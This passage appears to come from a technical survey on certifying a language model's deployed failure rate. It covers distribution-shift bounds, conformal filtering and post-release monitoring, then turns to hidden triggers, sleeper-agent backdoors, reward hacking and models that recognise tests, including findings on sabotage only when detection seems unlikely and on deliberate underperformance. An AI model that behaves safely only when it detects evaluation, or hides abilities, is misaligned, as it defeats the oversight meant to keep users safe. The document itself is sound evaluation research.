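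For a large sample, n_eff/n is close to 1 divided by the average squared weight. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) expresses this relationship using the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1. If no weight exceeds B, the average squared weight is at most B, so n_eff is at least about n/B. With 3,000 prompts and B = 10, n_eff is at least about 300, the number of relevant prompts in the ten-topic example.

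The number of evaluation prompts that importance sampling requires can grow exponentially as the distributions move apart. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proved that it is roughly exp(D(D_dep‖D_eval)), provided that the logarithm of the density ratio usually stays close to its mean. Small differences in wording add up over a long prompt. If the divergence is 0.1 nats per token, it reaches 20 nats over 200 independent tokens, and the required sample is roughly e^20, or about 485 million prompts.

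When the goal is to estimate the probability of a rare failure to within a small percentage of its true value, Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the relevant divergence is between the deployment prompts that lead to failure and the whole test distribution. A deliberately hard test can therefore require fewer prompts. Suppose one deployment prompt in 10,000 causes a failure, and the test raises the share of such prompts to 1% while keeping their relative frequencies the same. The test then needs on the order of 100 prompts instead of 10,000, with more needed for a precise estimate. To convert the result into a deployed failure rate, the developers must still know how common the test's hard prompts are in deployment.

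In practice, developers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment prompts. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a language model's score on a new programming benchmark in a similar way. It fits one statistical model to the old benchmark's prompts and another to the new benchmark's prompts, then reweights the old results by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Errors in these estimates carry over into the score. Capping large weights can make the result more stable, but *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this generally introduces bias.

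Weighting does not help when the test produces no failures, because the weighted score is zero whatever the weights are. A certificate then has to rely on an upper limit for the weights, as in the density-ratio bound. Weighting also cannot account for prompts missing from the test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that the guarantees typically become vacuous when the source distribution does not cover the target.

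The effective sample size, n_eff, does not reveal such a gap. If 5% of deployment prompts are missing from the test and the rest follow the test distribution, every test prompt has a weight of 0.95. Because the weights are equal, n_eff is the full 3,000.

### Protecting against a whole set of distributions

Instead of estimating D_dep, developers can assume that it lies within a certain distance of D_eval and calculate the worst failure rate in that range. The total-variation bound already does this. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance H, defined by

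H² = 1 − Σ √(P_eval(x) · P_dep(x)).

"Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions" (Weber et al., 2022) bounds how far a model's average loss, such as its failure rate, can move when the new prompt distribution is within a given Hellinger distance of the old one. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no prompts in common. The only information the method needs about the model is the average and variance of its losses on the old distribution, so it works for models of any size. Earlier methods generally required the loss to change smoothly with the input, which is hard to verify for a large network.

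For failures counted as 0 or 1 and a Hellinger distance of at most ρ, their bound becomes

R_dep ≤ r + 2ρ(1 − ρ²) · √((2 − ρ²) · r(1 − r)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2r),

where r is R_eval and ρ is not too large. With r = 0.1% and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 3.0%. Even if r were exactly zero, the last term would leave a limit of 2.0%. This is again the allowance for unseen prompts. If 5% of deployment prompts are missing from the test and the rest match, ρ is 0.16 and the bound for r = 0 is exactly 5%.

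Weber and colleagues' certificate covers every distribution within the chosen distance, so its limit is looser than necessary if the developers know more about the shift. When attacks make up half of the test prompts but 1% of deployment prompts, the Hellinger distance is 0.48, and with r = 0.1% the limit on the deployed failure rate is 43%. If the developers know that only the proportions of the two groups change, they can use B = 1.98, which gives a limit of 0.2%.

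The developers cannot use the test to choose ρ. They need deployment data or a convincing argument about how users will behave, and the guarantee fails if the real shift is larger than the ρ they chose. If a bank added new standing instructions, ρ would equal 1, because none of its prompts would exactly match a test prompt. To get any guarantee, the developers would have to assume that the new instructions do not affect safety, or test the model with them.

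### Adjusting a safety filter

Conformal methods can control a system's failure rate by adjusting one of its settings. Suppose a filter gives each of the chat model's responses a suspicion score and blocks those above a threshold. With n labelled calibration examples, conformal risk control chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies

(unsafe responses let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the case where the next response is unsafe and gets through. With 999 examples and a target α of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine unsafe responses. The chance that the next prompt leads to an unsafe response that the filter lets through is then at most 1%, averaged over possible calibration samples, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate.

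The guarantee requires the next prompt to be exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that their order carries no information. Under a known shift, each calibration example counts according to its density ratio, and the new prompt's own weight w replaces the added 1:

(Σ wᵢ · yᵢ + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α,

where yᵢ is 1 if the filter lets through an unsafe response. If the 999 weights average 1 and the new prompt has a weight of 50, the left-hand side is 4.8% even when the filter lets nothing unsafe through. No threshold can then meet the 1% target by this calculation, so the system would have to withhold its response. A prompt of a kind missing from the calibration set has infinite weight, and the left-hand side is 100%. The method thus offers no protection for new kinds of prompt except to refuse them, and to do that the system would have to recognize them.

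The developers again need unlabelled deployment prompts to estimate the weights. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) provides bounds for estimated weights but concludes that only a labelled audit can detect problems that do not show up in unlabelled data. A change in what counts as unsafe is one such problem. Online methods adjust the threshold as new outcomes arrive, so they need labels from deployment and respond to failures that have already happened. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) examines a version of these methods for foundation models.

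### Testing live traffic after release

Once the model is in use, developers can check whether R_dep has risen above the certified level. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper limit on R_eval from the original test and update a lower limit on R_dep as labelled responses arrive. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The alarm is designed to ignore changes in the prompts that do not increase failures.

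The lower limit is sequential, so it stays valid however often the developers check it. If the developers allow a 2.5% chance of error in each limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The distribution of prompts may keep changing, but the labelled observations must be independent.

Detecting a high failure rate takes time and labelled responses. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5% and the chat model's deployed failure rate is 1%. For a single check, the developers would typically need to label about 1,900 randomly chosen responses for the lower limit on the failure rate to pass the threshold, and continuous monitoring would require more. Meanwhile, a model receiving a million prompts a day would produce 10,000 unsafe responses a day.

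When the distribution changes, the test tracks the average failure rate since monitoring began, which can hide a recent jump. If the rate is 0.1% for 90 days and then rises to 5%, the average takes another eight days to reach 0.5%, assuming the same number of labels each day. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every time step and stops when any test raises an alarm. This finds recent changes sooner, but a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is about the average time until one does.

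A judge can reduce the amount of human labelling needed. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues use a small human-labelled sample to correct a judge's labels on live traffic, and their limit on false alarms holds however accurate the judge is. Ameur and colleagues used a similar correction for AI agents' scores. Methods such as *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) need no new human labels, but Zhang and colleagues object that these methods usually need many samples and depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are difficult to check.

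Live testing can include prompts that were missing from the tests before release, but only after users send them and reviewers sample them. If one prompt in 100,000 always leads to an unsafe response, the chat model, which receives about a million prompts a day, fails on about ten such prompts daily. A random sample of 1,900 responses has a 98% chance of including none of these failures.

Developers can also replace the old test with a sample of live traffic. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends setting aside some human labels for each new setting to check whether a judge's calibration still holds there. For the chat model, people could label 3,000 random responses from the first day of use. If they found no failures, the limit for that day's traffic would be 0.1%, without needing an allowance for shift. The same sample would support a limit for the following week only if the prompts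 stayed the same or the developers could bound how much they changed.

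## What can black-box testing not rule out?

Before release, developers rely heavily on black-box testing, in which evaluators see a model's responses but not its weights or the computation behind an answer. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives lower bounds on the error of forecasts based on this kind of testing. No method of making such forecasts can guarantee an error below these bounds.

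The bounds concern a model that behaves safely except when a prompt contains a trigger. A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input that the test rarely includes. Srivastava's examples are toxic language, which some users write all the time, and snow, which a self-driving car may encounter daily after being tested mostly on clear roads. Someone can also plant a trigger deliberately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the "sleeper agents" work of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to behave safely during evaluation and harmfully under deployment conditions. Standard safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour.

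The trigger mass is the share of prompts that activate the trigger, written q_eval for the test source and q_dep for deployment. The loss gap L is the difference between the model's failure rate on trigger prompts and its failure rate on all other prompts.

### Why a random test misses a rare trigger

The proof compares two chat models, one safe and one with a hidden trigger, that respond identically to every prompt without the trigger. If both fail at rate r on those prompts, the safe model's deployed failure rate is r and the other model's is r + q_dep·L. The evaluator must estimate R_dep without knowing which model is under test.

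Each test prompt avoids the trigger with probability 1 − q_eval, so all n prompts avoid it with probability (1 − q_eval)^n. When that happens, the two models' responses have the same distribution, so the evaluator learns nothing about which model produced them.

Now let a coin flip decide which model the evaluator receives. The estimate of R_dep falls on one side of the midpoint between the two true rates. If the test has missed every trigger, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time, and it is then off by at least q_dep·L/2. Multiplying the three factors gives

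expected error ≥ (q_dep·L/4) · (1 − q_eval)^n.

This is an average over the two models, so the expected error must be at least this large for one of them. Statisticians call the technique Le Cam's two-point method.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 1 in 10 deployment prompts, and the model fails exactly when it appears. Then q_eval = 0.00001, q_dep = 0.1 and L = 1. A test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger, and the expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points.

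| Test prompts | Chance of missing every trigger | Minimum expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 90% | 2.3 points |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.1 points |

The evaluator would need 100,000 prompts on average to encounter the first trigger and, by the rule of three, about 300,000 for a 95% chance of encountering one. If the model failed on only a tenth of trigger prompts, R_dep would be 1%, and the evaluator would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

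The constant in the bound is conservative. Whatever rate the evaluator reports, its distances from the two true rates add up to at least q_dep·L, so the bound still holds with a 2 in place of the 4. This raises the minimum error for 10,000 prompts to 4.5 points. An evaluator who ran no tests and always reported 5% would be off by exactly 5 points for either model, so in the worst case the 10,000 prompts improve the forecast by no more than half a point.

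The proof also assumes that the evaluator knows in advance that R_dep is either 0% or 10%, which makes the evaluator's task easier. A real evaluator who saw one failure in 300,000 prompts would know that the model can fail, but not how often users will send prompts of that kind.

### Why the upper bounds still hold

If the model with the trigger passes a test of 10,000 prompts without a failure, the resulting certificate is still valid. It limits R_eval to 0.03%, and the true R_eval is 0.001%. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) note in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that held-out testing relies only on i.i.d. sampling, so a hidden trigger cannot invalidate the certificate.

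If D_eval and D_dep match, q_dep and q_eval are the same number q, so a trigger common enough to matter in deployment is also common enough to turn up in the test. With L = 1, Srivastava's bound becomes (q/4)(1 − q)^n, which peaks at about 0.09/n when q is about 1/n. The rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 3/n, more than 30 times as high.

The example is also consistent with the bounds for shifted prompts. Trigger prompts are 10,000 times as likely in deployment as in the test, so the density-ratio bound multiplies the certified 0.03% by at least 10,000 and is vacuous. The total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is at least about 0.1, so the total-variation bound allows for the 10% failure rate.

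Developers who know which distributions to expect can do much better. Wu and colleagues studied how many prompts evaluators need to estimate a model's failure rate in m known environments at once. The number is roughly m times that for one environment if the environments have no prompts in common, but it grows only with the logarithm of m if a single test source covers them all well. The method reweights the same responses for each environment, as importance weighting does.

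### Evaluators who choose their prompts

Red teams, who try to provoke failures, do not draw prompts at random. They follow up on responses that look promising. Srivastava's second bound covers such adaptive evaluators by scattering the triggers so that earlier responses give no clues. A hash function, a rule whose results look random, assigns each prompt a number between 0 and 1, and a prompt is a trigger if its number is below q. Every new prompt then has probability q of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has already seen. The chance of finding one in n attempts is at most n·q, and the expected error for some model of this kind is at least

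(q·L/4) · (1 − n·q).

With q = 0.00001, L = 1 and 10,000 prompts, this bound is about 0.0002 percentage points, a ten-thousandth of the figure for random testing. It is smaller because it contains q where the earlier bound had q_dep. A hash function scatters triggers evenly, so on average a share q of the prompts in any distribution, including D_dep, are triggers. Srivastava remarks that this construction therefore cannot make q_dep much larger than q_eval. The abstract posted with the paper gives a stronger adaptive bound, q_dep·L/16, but the full text proves only the smaller one.

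Real triggers probably have more structure than those in the hash construction, which removes patterns by design. A red team that noticed slightly worse answers to questions about snow, for example, would ask more such questions. Practical defences against planted triggers also exploit structure, for example by looking for trigger prompts that cluster in the model's internal activations.

Wu and colleagues prove a related limit for claims that a model never fails, or almost never. Suppose a model accepts 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. No evaluator can use a million queries, however they are chosen, to reliably tell a perfect model from one that fails on about 275,000 inputs. The proof places all the failures in one unbroken block, which a very simple program can pick out, so hiding them does not require a large or sophisticated model. This limit is consistent with the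 rule of three, because the failures make up one input in 4 million, while a million random queries without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in a million.

q_dep can be far above q_eval against an adaptive evaluator only if prompts in deployment contain something the evaluator cannot guess. Srivastava's third result uses cryptography to construct such a case. The model becomes unsafe only if a prompt passes a hidden mathematical check, and a deployment system with a secret key can make every prompt pass. Evaluators without the key have practically no chance of producing a prompt that passes with any realistic amount of computing. The result fails if evaluators can run the model's check, and it depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

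A trigger could also be secret by accident. If a bank's standing instructions to the model contained a 20-digit reference number, every prompt in its product would include that number, and no outside evaluator would guess it. An evaluator who tested the model with the bank's actual instructions would not need to guess.

### Models that pass the same tests

Srivastava's bound for random testing falls towards zero as n grows, provided that the test source sometimes produces the trigger. If it never does (q_eval = 0), the bound stays at q_dep·L/4 for every n. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this case for tests made up of whole conversations.

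The theorem assumes that evaluators observe a finite set of possible conversations, that models can respond to clues about whether they are in a test, and that two models behave identically in all the tested conversations but differently elsewhere. Each possible test record then has the same probability under both models, so even repeating the test indefinitely cannot tell them apart. Passing the test shows only that a model is one of those that would pass, and these can behave differently in other conversations.

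Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to reach a goal on a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always mark the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In deployment, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other 48.4%. A few test layouts without guardrails would have revealed the difference, but more episodes with them would not have.

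The theorem follows almost directly from its third assumption, so its practical importance depends on whether such pairs of models exist. One objection is that training favours simple solutions, and a model that switches between two policies is more complicated than one that always behaves well. In reply, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output one label when told in its standing instructions that it was being evaluated, and another when told that it was deployed. It gave the right label every time on new prompts with the same instructions.

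But the switch was fragile. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases and gave no valid label in about two thirds of all cases. An evaluator who tried a few rewordings would have noticed a problem. The experiment shows that a small amount of deliberate training can create a switch, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary training, which contains no examples that teach the model to behave differently in deployment.

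Santos-Grueiro also bounds how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment. If the two are equally likely, and everything the model can observe carries I nats of information about which one it is in, the total variation between its behaviour in tests and in deployment is at most √(2I). This guarantees a difference of at most one percentage point only when I is at most 0.00005 nats. If the model can always tell which one it is in, I is 0.69 nats and the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

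### The case for looking inside the model

Two models can compute the same answers in different ways. A model with a hidden trigger has to check each prompt for it, even when the trigger is absent, and a safe model doesn't have to. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a formal condition. If the models' internal activations have different distributions on some of the tested prompts, evaluators who also record the activations can tell the models apart even when every answer is the same. The indistinguishability theorem does not apply in this case, because it assumes that evaluators see only inputs and outputs. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can find the difference reliably.

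Srivastava tries to calculate how many prompts such an approach would need. The evaluator has a probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and guesses whether the trigger is active. Let γ be the share of active triggers that the probe detects, minus the share of other prompts that it flags by mistake. According to the theorem, estimating R_dep to within an error e with probability 1 − β takes

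18 · ln(12/β) / (γ²e²)

prompts from the test source and as many from deployment. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, γ is 0.8. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million prompts from each source. The trigger mass q_eval does not appear in the formula, which seems to free the evaluator from having to find rare triggers.

That advantage comes from the deployment prompts, which black-box evaluators do not have in Srivastava's other theorems. Anyone with a random sample of deployment prompts could have a judge label the model's responses and average the labels. If the judge were accurate, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 18,000 prompts would give the same precision without a probe.

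The theorem's proof also has an algebra error where it corrects for the probe's mistakes. Suppose q_dep is 10%, the model always fails on triggers and never otherwise, and the probe is right 90% of the time. For a large deployment sample, the formula would give a failure rate of about 1.2% instead of 10%. The formal case for internal access therefore depends on Santos-Grueiro's condition, which establishes that a difference inside the model can be evidence but doesn't establish how much data an evaluator would need to find it.

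Even full access to a model cannot rule out every backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. If the defender has unlimited computing power, their chances depend on the VC dimension of the class of functions, much as in learning. The paper also proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that no computationally efficient defence works for general circuits. Defence is possible for simpler classes, and for decision trees it is easier than learning the function. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that for a large class of networks, even someone who reads all the weights cannot reliably tell a model with a planted backdoor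 from an honestly trained one.

These are also worst cases, and internal evidence has helped in practice. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It cites a blind exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did much better than a team without access to the data. Because the teams also differed in data access, the exercise does not isolate the benefit of the tools.

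Evaluators can also disturb a model's internals instead of reading them. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can prove that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, unless the model cooperates. It predicts that if a model is concealing an ability, adding random noise to its weights should bring back the answers it would otherwise have given. The effect should be weaker for tasks that need more layers of processing.

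### How likely is a hidden trigger?

Srivastava's bounds describe the worst model in a class designed to be difficult, and the paper states that they don't imply hidden triggers in typical trained models. Suppose the chat model's developers think there is a 1% chance that it has the trigger in the worked example. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the chance is still 0.91%. A test this small would barely change their estimate, whether it started high or low. After 300,000 prompts without a failure, the chance falls to about 0.05%.

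*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some gaps between tested and untested behaviour even if nobody plants a trigger. It models an AI agent that divides limited effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which its evaluation measures. If training pushes the agent towards a higher measured score, it puts less effort into the unmeasured aspects than its developers would want. Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents gain tools, because combinations of tools create new ways to fail, and the number of pairs rises from 45 with ten tools to 1,225 with 50. This neglect is a milder problem than a trigger that always causes failure, and the model gives no estimate of q_dep.

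The bounds also assume that the evaluator has no data from deployment, which is true only until release. A trigger that appears in one deployment prompt in ten is hard to find before release, but afterwards, reading 29 randomly chosen responses from the first day of use would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a million prompts a day, the chat model would have given about 100,000 unsafe responses by the end of that day.

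## What if the model can tell a test from real use?

The most harmful hidden triggers are common in deployment and missing from tests. Ordinary use can itself be such a trigger if the model can tell it from a test. A model's ability or tendency to recognize a test is called evaluation awareness. Test prompts may read like exam questions, mention companies that don't exist or come with tools that respond too conveniently. A model that has learned to notice these cues can behave safely when they are present and differently otherwise.

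A model that can tell a test from real use violates the i.i.d. assumption in an unusual way, because it can act on the difference between the two distributions. If users only ask about different topics from those in the test, the model's failures have no particular connection with which prompts became more common, so increases and decreases in the failure rate partly cancel. A model that recognizes tests can fail on exactly the prompts that are more common in deployment. If it does, the gap between R_eval and R_dep reaches the worst case of the total-variation bound.

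A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. In tests of ability, it may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

### Limiting the gap by what the model can know

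A model can only act on a difference that it can observe. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, uses this to turn the √(2I) limit on changes in behaviour into a limit on differences in loss. Let Z be everything the model observes during an interaction, and let the setting be either evaluation or deployment. By Theorem 3.1, any loss between 0 and B satisfies

|average loss in evaluation − average loss in deployment| ≤ B · √(2 · I(Z; setting)),

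where I is the mutual information in nats. For failures counted as 0 or 1, B is 1 and the left-hand side is the gap between R_eval and R_dep.

The proof is short when tests and deployment are equally likely. Let P and Q be the distributions of the model's behaviour in the two settings, t the total variation between them and M their average. The behaviour then carries ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M) nats about the setting. Because M lies halfway between P and Q, its total variation from each is t/2. By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence is at least 2(t/2)² = t²/2, and so is their average. The behaviour depends on the setting only through what the model observes, so it carries at most I nats about the setting. Therefore t²/2 ≤ I, so t ≤ √(2I). The same argument works for the prompt and response together, which matters when a response is unsafe only in reply to certain prompts.

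At I = 0.01 nats, the limit is 14 percentage points. A cue that pointed to the correct setting 57% of the time would carry this much information. A model that failed whenever the cue pointed to deployment would fail on 43% of test prompts and 57% of deployment prompts, so the bound is almost exact.

For a model that never fails in tests, the limit is much lower. If its deployed failure rate is x, a record of which responses were unsafe carries about (x/2) · ln 2 nats about the setting when x is small. That information cannot exceed I, so x is at most about 2.9 · I. With I = 0.01, the deployed failure rate could reach 2.9%, for example if the model failed whenever it saw a cue that appeared in 2.9% of deployment prompts and never in tests. The limit is below 0.1% only if I is below 0.00035 nats.

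Evaluators have to calculate I as if half of all prompts were tests. Suppose they used the real odds instead, and only one in a million prompts came from a test. Even if the model recognized every test, I would be only 0.000015 nats, because there is so little uncertainty about the setting. The formula would then limit the gap to 0.5 points, although the model could behave completely differently in tests. The theorem also holds only if the same response counts as equally unsafe in both settings. If judges excused a deleted file in a simulation but not in a real office, the two failure rates would differ even for a model that behaved identically.

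The bound is hard to use mainly because nobody can calculate I for long conversations. Santos-Grueiro calls this calculation "generally intractable" and tries instead to reduce the information that reaches the model's decisions. During fine-tuning, a small classifier reads the activations in the model's last layer and predicts the setting. The training rewards the model for doing its task and for making the classifier fail.

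Santos-Grueiro tried this on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, using three artificial failures. The models were meant to agree that the Earth is flat if the user's profile mentioned that belief, to add a command deleting a database table if the prompt gave the year as 2026, and to reveal a secret key if the prompt contained a debugging marker. In five of the six combinations of model and failure, the failure disappeared at some training strength, but the year-triggered failure in Qwen persisted at every strength tried. In all three Llama cases, the failure came back when the training strength was increased further.

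The Qwen results on the flat-Earth prompt also show that a classifier's failure to detect a test doesn't prove that the model can't detect it. The classifier fell to chance at about half the pressure needed to stop the behaviour, so the model could still act on a cue that the classifier could no longer detect. Each result rests on only one or two fixed prompts.

### How easily models recognize tests

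Any detector that can tell test prompts from deployment prompts sets a lower limit on the total variation between them. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. They also used monitors to search GPT-5.2's reasoning for two signs of awareness: explicit thoughts that it was in an alignment test, and "metagaming", or reasoning about the oversight process. The study's replayed conversations were real ones for which GPT-5.2 had generated a new final response.

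| Source of transcripts | Detector flags an evaluation | Explicit test awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed production | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
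| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (software tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The lowest flag rate for a traditional evaluation is 93.5 points above the production rate. Total variation is at least as large as any such difference, so it is above 0.9 for every evaluation in the table. If the two settings were equally likely, the flags alone would provide at least 0.56 nats of information about the setting, out of a maximum of 0.69, and Theorem 3.1 is vacuous at that level.

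Letting the detector read GPT-5.2's responses as well as its prompts does not weaken the conclusion, because the same model wrote the responses in both settings. Any difference between the transcripts must therefore come from the prompts, tools and other surroundings. The detector's reasoning mostly mentioned obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on production transcripts mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

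The comparison between production and replay proves much less. The two flag rates differ by 0.26 percentage points, so this detector can hardly separate the two groups, but that sets no upper limit on the total variation. If every replayed conversation contained the wrong date, a model that noticed could recognize all of them while the detector still flagged about 5% of both groups. The figures also don't show that the detector's true flag rates are equal. With 300,000 production and 224,000 replayed transcripts, the difference is about four standard errors if the transcripts are independent.

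This comparison was also easier than a real forecast. GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but before a release, a new model has to continue its predecessor's. Li and colleagues asked models to judge how test-like other models' deployment transcripts were, and found that which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgments. The effect remained when they regenerated up to the last nine messages with a different model. The largest difference was between transcripts from Claude models and those from GPT and Gemini models, so the effect may be smaller between successive versions of one model.

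Coding agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and networks that change. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools' outputs, then showed another copy of the model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session. When the simulator had no extra information, the second copy picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could use the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

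### Realistic surroundings and suspicious tasks

Making a simulation more realistic cannot hide an unusual task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this problem in coding environments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's awareness of being tested that is caused by the environment, such as implausible tool outputs, from awareness caused by the task.

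To separate the two, they took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They summarized the tasks and had another model simulate a user and tools for them. A model then saw one real and one simulated transcript and had to pick the simulated one. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

This result also implies a lower limit on total variation. If the total variation is t, the two distributions share a common part with weight 1 − t. With probability (1 − t)², both transcripts in a pair come from this part, and an observer can only guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so an accuracy of 62% requires t to be at least 0.13, ignoring sampling error. That is far below the 0.9 for traditional evaluations, but still too large for a useful certificate. An accuracy well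 below 50% would also be evidence of a difference, because reversing the answers would raise it well above 50%.

The models could still recognize the tests that mattered most for safety, in which they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. All the models tested identified these scenarios as more evaluation-like than real coding sessions, often citing the sensitivity and high stakes of the work. The Opus 4.5 version mentioned, without being asked, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

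Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same tasks arise in deployment, the model should be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its behaviour. This argument is sound for sensitive research tasks that companies already give to models. It doesn't cover situations that so far occur only in tests, such as an attack on a person the model believes is fictional.

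They found no confirmed sabotage but warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident of escaping detection. Such a model would pass these tests because the signs that it is being tested would also make it less confident of escaping detection.

### What a detector responds to

Models appear to be getting better at recognizing tests. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts and reported each model's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The formula for pairs also applies to AUROC, so the lowest score implies a total variation of at least 0.31 between the test and deployment transcripts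 in this collection, and the highest implies at least 0.53. Some of that difference may come from the writing styles of the models that produced the transcripts.

Measured AUROC also depends on the wording of the question. It was up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set of questions than with questions chosen separately for each model. Li and colleagues treat a model's performance on a direct question as an upper limit on what it would recognize spontaneously, provided that it answers honestly, a condition nobody has tested.

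A detector can separate tests from real use by relying on the format of the prompts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat prompts. When another model rewrote chat prompts as benchmark questions, such as multiple-choice items, a probe flagged 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as evaluations. It flagged none of a set of conversational prompts standing in for informal evaluations.

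Training the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format reduced false alarms on rewritten prompts to 7.2% and raised detection of the informal evaluations to 100%. However, those informal evaluations were the opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, so the improved probe may have learned to recognize that dataset instead of evaluations in general.

Format sensitivity weakens the claim that a model understands its situation, because a model can behave differently when it sees multiple-choice options without knowing that they indicate a test. It does not weaken the limits on total variation. Whether the model understands its situation or only reacts to format matters more for the remedy. Developers can remove a format cue by rewriting the test, but a model that reasons about a prompt's purpose may find other evidence that it is being tested.

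Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small open models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations involved format or artificial details. In the largest models tested, with around 12 billion parameters, about 35% involved memories of known benchmarks or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt. The models' explanations may not describe how they reached their answers.

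A model's responses are also a poor guide to whether its activations distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Probes on each model's activations separated test prompts from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But on prompts from an honesty test, a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The mutual information between the probe's reading and the judge's score for the same prompt was less than 0.04 nats, roughly what a random direction in the activations would give. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognize one.

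### From recognizing a test to behaving differently

Recognition alone does not make a test misleading. Suppose a model fails on a share f_test of the prompts it takes for tests and a share f_real of the others. Let a_eval and a_dep be the shares of evaluation and deployment prompts that it takes for tests. If nothing else affects its failures,

R_dep − R_eval = (a_eval − a_dep) · (f_real − f_test).

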